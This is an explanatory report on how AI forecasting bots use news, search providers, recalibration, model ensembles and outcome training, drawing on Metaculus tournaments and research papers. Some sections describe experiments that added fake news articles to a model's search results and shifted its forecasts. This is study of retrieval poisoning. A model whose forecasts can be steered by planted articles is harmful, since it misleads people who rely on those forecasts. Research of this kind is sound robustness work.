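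Yet search improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models in *Hindcast*, most of which were about as small as those in Lu and Zhang's study. This may be partly because Ye and colleagues balanced the outcomes of their questions, so about half the events happened, compared with 17% in the full pool of resolved markets. Suppose reading the news raises a model's forecasts from 30% to 50% on every question. If 15% of the events happen, its Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.25. If half of them happen, the same increase improves the score from 0.29 to 0.25.

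Ye and colleagues also kept only questions on which Reddit contained strong evidence, judged partly by how well the posts supported the actual outcome. This favors search because it tends to exclude questions where the discussion was misleading. On an ordinary set of questions, where most events don't happen and some coverage is misleading, search would probably help these models less and could make their forecasts worse.

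## Do more varied sources make AI forecasts better calibrated?

One misleading report can push many forecasts in the same direction, so it seems sensible for AI forecasters to read more widely. Bots that use more search tools have tended to score better, but the evidence is weak, and different tools often find the same news. In theory, the benefit of wider reading depends on how many independent origins the reports have. An experiment with invented company data supports this, but nobody seems to have tested it on real forecasting questions.

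### Four kinds of variety

A bot forecasting whether OpenAI would file an S-1 by mid-March could have read ten articles instead of three, taken them from ten publishers instead of one, or searched with the AI search engine Perplexity as well as AskNews. All of these changes could still have led it back to the same Wall Street Journal report. Evidence from a separate origin, such as another reporter's own source or figures on how long other companies took to file, would have been more informative.

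*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) separates the error in an original source from the error that each report adds in retelling it. Averaging several reports of the same source reduces only the retelling errors. If all these errors are independent and typically 10 points, a single report is off by about 14 points. The average of 16 reports is off by about 10.3 points if they share a source and by about 3.5 if each has its own.

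Separate origins can still have the same slant. Ten reporters might each have a source at a different bank, but all the banks may want the share sale to go ahead. In Bara's model, the errors of different origins are unrelated, so it doesn't cover this case. Adding the record of past filings is more likely to correct the slant than adding another banker's account.

### Why origins are hard to count

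Two matching reports can look the same whether or not one is a copy of the other. Bara shows that a program that sees only the reports must therefore give a wrong forecast in at least one of these cases. If the event has even odds beforehand and each report is right 70% of the time, the forecast will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of the two cases.

Counting publishers can overstate how varied a forecast's sources are, because different publishers may carry the same article. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search engines cited syndicated and copied versions of articles.

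Comparing the wording of reports is also a poor way to count their origins. Bara tested software that groups similar reports and treats each group as one origin. Changing how the reports presented their evidence changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average. Quadrupling the true number of origins changed it by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Medical researchers have a better way to trace where reports come from. According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, reviewers who follow the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, link all the reports of one study and keep the useful information from each. Software can help by using publication records to find articles about the same registered trial. News stories have no registration numbers, so a forecasting system has to rely on credits such as "according to the Wall Street Journal", which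 outlets may leave out.

When a system finds reports with the same origin, linking them is usually better than discarding all but one. The puzzles from Shao and colleagues had three reports per source. When errors within a source had a correlation of 0.3, a rule that kept only each source's earliest report was typically 15 points from the right answer, while a rule that took each source's majority verdict was typically 7 points away. When the reports were exact copies, both rules gave the right answer.

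The model also has to use what it is told about where reports come from. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when given three reports instead of one, even with a note that all the reports were reprints of one news-agency story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. A system that correctly traces reports to their origins may therefore still need a strong model to make use of that information.

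### Do bots with more sources score better?

Most of the evidence on real questions comes from Metaculus's surveys of bot makers. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) reports that 39 developers, including 29 prize winners, answered the fall 2025 survey. Metaculus found that bots with more research sources tended to score higher, and its *FutureEval* states this strongly, calling breadth "the predictor." Prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources, compared with 1.00 for the others.

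Metaculus asked about research sources again in spring 2026, and the correlation was less than half as large as before. The intervals in the table are approximations based on the correlations and sample sizes.

| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot makers in the analysis | 39 | 42 |
| Correlation between number of sources and score | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.12 to 0.65 | −0.12 to 0.47 |
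| Score used | Total | Average per question |

None of the 33 features in the spring survey was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. This is weak evidence against using more sources, because the survey was small. A true correlation of 0.42 would have had only about a one-in-three chance of being significant after the correction on its own. The gap between the two surveys' correlations could easily be due to chance. Together, the surveys suggest a modest positive correlation, perhaps around 0.3, though some developers may have answered both.

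The drop may be partly due to the use of different scores. A bot that rarely crashes answers more questions, so it tends to have a higher total score. If careful developers both add search tools and keep their bots running, the number of sources will correlate with the total score even if the extra sources don't improve any forecast. The spring analysis avoided much of this problem by using average scores and including only bots with at least 100 scored forecasts.

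Effort and money could also explain the correlation. In the fall, winners made about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for the others. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, while the bottom half spent $0.50. Everyone who reported at least 80 hours of work won a prize, although hours worked had almost no correlation with score overall (0.08). A developer who pays for a third search service may also pay for a better model and more forecasts per question, and the survey can't separate these effects.

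Prize winners were also overrepresented among the respondents, because they had to complete the spring survey to receive their money. They made up 62% of the respondents in the analysis, compared with 28% of all participating bot owners.

Some sources could raise a bot's score while making its errors more like the crowd's. In the spring survey, checking similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets had one of the highest correlations with score, at 0.34, though the correlation wasn't significant after the correction.

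### Swapping one search provider for another

Metaculus has also run bots that use the same model but different search providers, so differences in developers' skill don't affect the comparison. In early 2025, Wilson and Bash of Metaculus found that AskNews did better than Exa and Perplexity when OpenAI's o1 made the forecasts, but the confidence intervals overlapped. *Does Your Bot's Search Provider Matter?*, a longer Metaculus study published in May 2026, covers three tournaments in 2025. No provider had a statistically significant advantage, and different providers did best in different seasons.

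The largest single test, in spring 2026, compared eleven search setups on the model DeepSeek-R1. Metaculus reports that Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.47 peer points per question (95% interval −2.04 to 8.99), just ahead of AskNews with 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). The AskNews interval overlapped those of all but three other setups, two from Exa and one using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One of the eleven bots did no research, and its interval overlapped with that of AskNews, a leading news search. So the test couldn't clearly separate the two, although search has made a large difference in other studies. A test this noisy could easily miss a real difference between two providers. Comparing the bots question by question would be more sensitive than comparing their intervals, because luck in the outcomes affects all the bots.

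Even a precise result would reveal little about source diversity, because each setup replaced one way of searching the web with another, and the providers may index many of the same articles. To test diversity, researchers would have to count the independent origins of the material each bot read.

### Local news and primary data

AI search can narrow the range of news a forecaster sees. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines and four AI systems about 1,901 news events in nine countries. They varied the language of the question and whether the user appeared to be in the United States or the country concerned.

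They measured variety as an effective number of outlets, which is one divided by the chance that an outlet picked at random from one answer is the same as one picked at random from another. A system that drew evenly on 100 outlets would score 100. If it took half its sources from one outlet and spread the rest over thousands, it would score about four.

For English questions about a single country, every AI system had a lower effective number of outlets than the search engines. Results were mixed for questions in the local language, and Grok used a wider range of outlets than the search engines did. When local users asked in their own language, only 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic, and the AI systems' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower.

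These results suggest that AI forecasts of a Peruvian election, for example, could depend heavily on the same foreign outlets. But Kerche and colleagues measured sources rather than accuracy, and they tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The comparison was also uneven because it covered each search engine's first ten results but only the sources that GPT cited.

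Models can be less accurate when they read sources in languages other than English. Kerche and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others in which models answered questions from news in five languages. The models got 61.6% right when the researchers translated the documents into English, and 57.6% when they didn't.

Using primary data is a more direct way to avoid relying on the news. One question in the spring tournament asked for the average US gasoline price in April 2026, and Metaculus settled it with figures from the US Energy Information Administration. A bot that reads the agency's page doesn't depend on which price changes reporters found interesting. The tournament's winner, GreeneiBot2, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question and has a model read them, though Metaculus cautions that this may not be why it won. In the survey, extracting data directly from web pages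 correlated with score at 0.33, but this wasn't significant after the correction. Primary data also helps less on questions with no official data series, such as whether a ceasefire will hold.

### One forecast per article

A system can also change how it combines the articles it already has. Lu and Zhang had the small model Qwen forecast from each article separately, plus once without any article, and took the median. On their 500 questions, this improved its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. They attribute the gain to the model no longer raising its forecast as the number of articles grows. But the score was still much worse than the 0.159 the same model achieved without news.

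In the earlier example of one report repeated by five outlets, a model that read each article separately would correctly forecast 43% each time, and the median would also be 43%. If the five reports had separate origins, the right forecast would be 98%, but the median would still be 43%. Taking the median gives no extra weight to agreement between reports, so it avoids overcounting repetition but also misses independent confirmation.

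It also fails if most of the articles share the same mistake. Lu and Zhang added fake articles supporting Yes to the news collection. With one fake per question, the median forecast rose by only about 3 points. With five, it rose by 13, compared with 21 when the model read all the articles together. Those five fakes accounted for about five of every seven forecasts, so they largely determined the median. A genuine but mistaken story that filled most of the search results would have the same effect.

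Lu and Zhang also tried to keep out fake articles by using only the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 publishers. This changed the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.248, which suggests that the thousands of smaller publishers added little useful evidence, though the frequent publishers may have supplied most of the articles anyway. The restriction blocked fakes from unknown publishers but not fakes that carried the names of approved publishers.

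### Dividing the evidence among models

If several models each read something different, their combined forecast should draw on more information and be less likely to repeat one source's error. Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested this in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, using 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They had a model condense forecasters' comments on each question into three non-overlapping pieces of information. In some groups of three models, each model got one piece, while in others every model got all three. The groups contained either three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) or three copies of the same model.

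Each model made a forecast, read the other two forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then forecast again. The table shows the Brier scores of the groups' median forecasts.

| Models | Information | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Divided | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Different | Shared | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Same | Divided | 0.169 | 0.170 |
| Same | Shared | 0.171 | 0.177 |

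The groups with divided information scored slightly better throughout, even though each model started with only a third of it, but these differences are small. Schneider and Schramm tested only the effect of discussion, which was significant only for different models with shared information (p = 0.014), and they didn't correct for running four tests.

A more basic problem with the experiment is that the models' forecasts were not significantly more accurate with one piece of information, or with all three, than with none. If the information didn't help, there was little to gain from dividing it up. The summaries may have left out useful details, or the models may already have had enough information.

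The three pieces also didn't necessarily have separate origins. For a question about US unemployment claims, one piece gave the national total for the week ending May 31, and another gave the states with the largest changes that week. Their contents don't overlap, but an error in that week's data could affect both. The third piece, on announced job cuts and private-sector hiring, came from elsewhere.

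Calibration didn't differ clearly between the groups. Copies of one model with divided information appeared best calibrated, and copies with shared information appeared worst, mainly because of one outlier around 80%. Schneider and Schramm judged calibration by eye, and 202 questions split evenly across ten probability levels would leave only about 20 at each.

### What wider reading can cost

Dividing the information also made the results noisier in Schneider and Schramm's study, doubling the standard deviation of the change in Brier score after discussion. They describe this as roughly twice the variance, but doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance, so a study would need about four times as many questions to detect the same improvement. With divided information, reliably detecting an improvement of 0.009 would take about 1,000 questions.

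More sources can also make a model's forecasts worse. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) asked models about past events with and without sources they had found. The sources generally helped with widely covered events, such as large moves in a stock index. They tended to make forecasts worse when the answer depended on a precise figure, such as a politician's approval rating, probably because the models mixed up similar numbers and dates in the sources.

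Another danger is false balance, or giving both sides equal space when one is much more likely. Lu and Zhang added five invented articles per question that gave equal weight to Yes and No. Only 15% of the events happened, so the articles made most of them seem more likely than they were. In the cautious setup, the average forecast rose by 7 points and the Brier score worsened from 0.184 to 0.227. A developer who varies a bot's reading by finding one article for each side could cause the same problem.

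Wider searches can also bring in unreliable sources, and a relevance filter won't necessarily remove them. The model rated Lu and Zhang's fake articles 5.8 out of 6 for relevance on average, compared with 3.4 for real ones, and a stricter filter removed real articles faster than fake ones. Reading fewer articles doesn't necessarily make forecasts safer either. Five fake articles raised forecasts by 29 points in the cautious setup, which kept at most five articles, and by 21 points in the ordinary one, which kept up to ten.

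### The missing experiment

Bara's study comes closest to testing the effect of independent origins. A small language model read short memos about an invented company and estimated its revenue. Each memo counted as a separate origin because it had its own error. A formula then combined 16 estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time.

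The range contained the true figure for 92.7% of the 300 companies when each of the 16 estimates came from a different memo, but for only 40% when all 16 came from the same memo. The single-memo result was poor partly because the model tended to misread the memo in the same way each time. Errors in repeated readings had a correlation of about 0.72, so asking the model again removed little of the error.

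This is strong evidence that 16 reports can be much less informative than they appear. But the improvement was almost guaranteed, because the formula assumed independent errors and the experiment gradually made that assumption true. Real news also often has a common slant, which the memos lacked, and an AI forecaster weighs news by judgment rather than with a fixed formula.

A test on real events could keep the model and the number of documents the same and vary only the number of origins. For each open question, researchers would find eight reports with separate origins, asking journalists about their sources if the articles don't make them clear. The model would then forecast from several sets of eight documents. One set would contain all eight reports, and the others would contain four, two or one of them, plus enough rewritten versions of those reports to make eight documents. The documents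 should be similar in length and date. The researchers should choose at random which reports to repeat, so that sets with fewer origins don't systematically contain better or worse reporting.

They would then compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened, separately for each topic and probability level. This would take many questions. If 30% of the events on a topic happen, the standard error of that share is 4.6 points with 100 independent questions and 2.3 points with 400. Splitting the questions by probability level as well would take even more. Measuring how far the forecasts moved between sets would take fewer questions than telling which set was better calibrated, because luck in the outcomes would affect every set equally.

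If the model treats repeated reports as independent evidence, its forecasts should be most overconfident when all the reports have one origin and become better calibrated as the number of origins grows. If it already gives repeated reports little extra weight, more origins should make its forecasts more accurate without changing calibration much. If forecasts on a topic are, say, 15 points too high regardless of the number of origins, the reports may share a slant or the model itself may be biased. Adding a set in which official data or base rates replace half the news reports would help show whether a different kind of evidence can correct this error.

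## Can recalibration, mixed models or training on outcomes correct a shared error?

A developer who can't improve what a model reads can still adjust its forecasts afterwards (recalibration), average them with other forecasts, or train the model on how past events turned out. Recalibration gives bots a small and fairly dependable gain, but mainly by correcting errors that recur across all kinds of questions. Mixing models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Training on outcomes could in principle teach a model to disagree with a mistaken consensus, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

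### Adjusting forecasts by formula

Platt scaling, the last step in the AIA Forecaster, fits a logistic curve to past forecasts and their outcomes. If p is the original forecast and p′ the adjusted one,

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = a + b ln[p/(1 − p)].

A value of b above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a value below 1 pulls them towards it. The number a moves every forecast towards Yes or No. Fitting the curve means finding the a and b that best match past outcomes.

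Suppose a model hedges and also leans towards Yes, so the fit gives b = 1.5 and a = −0.69. The rule then raises the odds to the power of 1.5 and halves the result. A forecast of 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.5, or 33%. A forecast of 20% falls to 6%. A forecast of 80% stays at 80%, because the two corrections cancel (odds of 4 become 8, then 4 again).

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from its first two tournaments of 2025. This improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions (p = 0.00052) and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. By comparison, the best model trailed the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 0.020 in October 2025.

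Alur and colleagues set a to 0 and b to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, rather than fitting the curve to their own results. This improved the Brier score on one set of ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the curve to those questions gave 0.1071. Fitting it to an older set gave 0.1104, about half the gain, so a correction learned on one set of questions may carry over only partly to another.

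When a is 0, the formula can't correct a lean towards Yes, because it pushes forecasts away from 50% equally in both directions, moving 60% to 67% and 40% to 33%. Moving 60% to 67% improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 63% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Like other forms of extremizing, the formula worsens forecasts above 50% that a misleading story has already made too high.

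Some bot makers do nearly the opposite and cap their forecasts. In Metaculus's fall 2025 survey, 38% of prize winners limited how close to 0% or 100% their bots could go, and among winners this correlated with score at 0.48. Metaculus's logarithmic scoring helps explain why. Forecasting 99% instead of 95% gains about 4 points if the event happens and loses 161 if it doesn't, so a cap at 95% raises the average score if more than 2.5% of the events forecast at 99% don't happen. A cap reduces the points lost when every model misreads the same report, but it leaves the forecast on the wrong side of 50%.

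### Errors that differ by topic

A single recalibration curve adjusts all forecasts of 60% by the same amount, so it can't correct a model whose forecasts are too high on one topic and too low on another. Correcting both errors requires a separate curve for each topic, and most topics have too few resolved questions to fit one.

The table shows how uncertain such a correction would be if a developer estimated only the value of a for each topic. The standard error for n questions is 1/√(0.16n), assuming the questions are independent and the forecasts are about 20% or 80%. The last column shows where a 60% forecast that needs no correction could end up, within one standard error either way.

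| Resolved questions on the topic | Standard error of a | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 40% to 77% |
| 64 | 0.31 | 52% to 67% |
| 400 | 0.13 | 57% to 63% |

Each season's tournament has about ten yes-or-no questions per category, so collecting 400 in one category would take 40 seasons, and developers would have replaced their models many times by then.

*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* used 64 yes-or-no questions to examine a claim that the community's forecasts about AI were close to chance. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts had a Brier score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A score at that level is poor evidence of miscalibration, so a recalibration curve fitted to those questions could be correcting for bad luck.

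One compromise is to start from the curve for all questions and apply only part of each topic's apparent correction. If the right values of a typically differ by 0.4 between topics, the best share to apply is 0.4²/(0.4² + standard error²), which is about 20% with ten questions and 91% with 400. A new topic therefore gets almost no correction of its own, even if the consensus about it is very wrong.

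### Larger teams of bots

Adding more bots to a team helps at first and then hurts. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson (2026) calculated how teams of different sizes would have scored against the Pros in spring and compared team sizes in the summer results.

| Season | Bot team | Score against the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Best bot alone | −4.51 |
| Spring 2026 | Best two to ten | about −2 |
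| Summer 2026 | Best ten | −0.26 |
| Summer 2026 | All 274 | −12.08 |

A score of −12.08 means that the full team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the Pros did.

It would be easy to conclude that 274 bots did badly because they repeated one another's mistakes. But each added bot is also usually weaker than the last. Suppose ten equally accurate bots take on an eleventh. If all their errors are independent, the average improves as long as the newcomer's error variance is less than 2.1 times that of the others. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is only about 1.09 times. A falling score could therefore mean that the added bots are much noisier, or that they are slightly worse and share the others' errors. (Metaculus takes the median on yes-or-no questions, so these limits are only a guide.)

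A fairer test would compare teams of equally skilled bots, some built on one model and others on several. The leading bots may not vary much. The ten highest-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4.

Team size also affects comparisons over time. Metaculus's bot team had only one bot at the end of 2024 and scored −8.9. In spring 2026, the official team had ten bots and scored −1.25, while the best single bot scored −4.51. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to come from better individual bots and the rest from combining them, though the 2024 score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

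### Choosing models that disagree

Developers can also look for models whose errors differ, even if some are less accurate. Suppose one model is typically 20 points from the right probability and another is 25 points away. A weighted average of their forecasts can beat the stronger model only if their errors have a correlation below 20/25, or 0.8. With the best weights, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the typical error from 20 points to 18.9, and a correlation of 0.2 reduces it to 17.1.

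Mantic chose models on this principle in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic's best mix had five forecasts. Two came from gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Mantic had trained on the outcomes of past events, and one each came from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. In the test described earlier, where Mantic removed one model at a time, only Grok 4 was harder to replace than the trained model.

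Mantic seems to have chosen and scored the mix on the same questions, which makes the winning mix look better than it would on new ones. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. Although the training set excluded the test questions, training on later outcomes could have given the model information that the other models lacked. That would raise its score and make its forecasts less like the others', so a benefit from leaked information would look like a benefit from combining different models.

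For the same reason, Jan Flatley-Feldman added Grok to nostreambot, which came 11th in the spring tournament, but Metaculus reports no measurement of whether this helped. The bot normally takes the median of its models' forecasts, which limits the influence of any one model. If four models give 70%, 72%, 74% and 76%, their median and average are both 73%. Adding a forecast of 40% from Grok lowers the median to 72% and the average to 66%. The median therefore limits the damage if Grok is wrong, but it also keeps nearly all of any error the other four share.

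### Learning from the crowd or from events

Training a model on outcomes, unlike training it to match human forecasts, rewards it for departing from a mistaken consensus. Suppose a crowd gives a 60% chance to each of a group of events that the model can't tell apart, and 40% of them happen. A model trained to match the crowd does best by forecasting 60% for each event, but one trained to minimize its Brier score against the outcomes does best by forecasting 40%.

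Metaculus tried the first approach on a prompt rather than a model, automatically tuning a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the community prediction. The new prompt produced closer forecasts than the original. But on about 350 live questions in fall 2025, it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. Tuning the prompt this way may have added the crowd's mistakes to the model's forecasts, but Metaculus, which published the result in May 2026, also considered other explanations, such as outdated community forecasts and an unrepresentative set of questions.

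The difference may also be luck. In spring 2026, a leading Metaculus bot's average score was typically uncertain by three or four points either way. A GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt, though perhaps not the same one, came seventh of Metaculus's 65 bots that season.

Several developers have trained models on outcomes instead. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster mainly on questions that another model had written from news articles. Lightning Rod, the company behind Foresight-32B, uses a method it calls Foresight Learning. According to its *From Metric to Prediction*, the model is given only what was known at the time, gives a probability and is scored on what happened.

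| Model | Reported result |
|---|---|
| OpenForecaster (8 billion parameters) | Better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions |
| Foresight-32B | Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions, against 0.211 for the larger Qwen3-235B |
| Mantic's gpt-oss-120b | Rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100 |

Training on outcomes can make a model more accurate. It should also correct a general lean towards Yes, since a model that sees thousands of outcomes can learn how often events fail to happen. Similar questions in the previous tournament had resolved to Yes 18.8% of the time, and giving every event on Mantic's test that chance would have scored 22.3. But higher overall accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned to disagree with the crowd when the crowd is wrong. To test that, researchers would need to pick topics on which past crowds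 leaned in one direction, then check on new questions whether the model leans less that way than it did before training.

### What outcomes can't teach quickly

A model learns very little from a single yes-or-no outcome. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model has a good chance of getting such a question right by bad reasoning, which training then reinforces. This is one reason they mostly used questions that ask for a name or place.

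Those questions have a different problem when the right answer is hard to guess. Chandak and colleagues' version of the Brier score gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the probability the model gives its answer. If a model has a 10% chance of naming the right person and sets q to 0.1, its expected reward is only 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero earns 0, so guessing gains the model very little. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for each right answer raised the expected reward for the 10% guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

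Training on yes-or-no questions has a similar weakness with rare events. Forecasting 3% for events that happen 1% of the time worsens the average Brier score by only 0.0004, compared with 0.04 for forecasting 60% for events that happen 40% of the time. Training therefore does little to correct a threefold error about a rare disaster.

The training data often leave out distant events entirely. The recipe in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* trains only on events whose markets all closed before the model's cutoff date. If the data covered one year and new questions opened at a steady rate, about 92% of one-month questions would close before the cutoff, compared with 17% of ten-month questions and none that run for more than a year.

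Even thousands of training questions may provide few independent outcomes to learn from. All of Mantic's training questions come from one period of about 16 months, so a single surprise, such as a sudden change in trade policy, could determine the answers to many of them. The model might then replace the old consensus with a rule that fits only that period.

The news can also bias outcome training through the choice of questions, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge of their own news-based questions. Training on these questions alone didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no Metaculus questions, so they also trained the final model on 2,000 Metaculus questions of that kind. The news-based questions need careful checking too, because more than 40% of those that passed an earlier filter still contained the answer. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, reports that training on the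 uncurated questions made forecasts worse.

### Adding a market price or human forecasts

Combining an AI forecast with a market price can improve on both if the AI's disagreements with the market are partly right. Alur and colleagues tested this on 322 questions from a prediction market, with forecasts for five dates each. The AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111 (lower is better), but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106. The best average gave the AI about one-third of the weight (95% interval 12% to 47%).

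The three scores imply that the AI's forecasts typically differed from the market's by about 21 points, so it wasn't just copying prices. The AIA Forecaster improved the combined forecast even though it did worse than the market. Dominus found that most ForecastBench entries also did worse than the market, but that doesn't rule out their improving a combined forecast too.

The gain may not come entirely from separate information. If the market's prices were too confident, mixing in more cautious forecasts would help even if those forecasts contained nothing new. A fairer test would recalibrate the prices first and then check whether adding the AI forecasts still improved accuracy. The forecasts were also about past events, so some searches may have returned information from after the forecast date. By a rough calculation, such leaks would have had to reveal the answer in about 8% of cases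 to produce the whole gain. Alur and colleagues found later information in about 1.65% of search results, but each forecast uses many searches, so the share of forecasts affected could be higher.

The result was different on 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 when combined with the market price, so its paper concluded that the price added nothing. However, the system also scored 0.075 in the earlier test, when it could see the price. If its forecasts already took the price into account, adding it again would achieve little.

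Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had explored whether the top systems forecast independently or were "aggregating market prices with extra steps". Researchers could test this by blocking a system's access to prices on live questions, then measuring how much more accurate a recalibrated market price becomes when combined with the system's forecasts.

Combining the bots' forecasts with the Pros' would probably have gained nothing in spring 2026. The bots' average score of −1.25 and its interval imply that a plain average of the two teams' forecasts would have scored at most about −0.2 against the Pros, slightly worse than using the Pros alone. The two teams' forecasts were too similar for averaging to make up for the bots' slightly lower accuracy.

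People can also use AI while forming their own forecasts. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which those with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate. But if the assistant is wrong, its users may make the same mistake, and averaging their forecasts with the AI's won't remove it.
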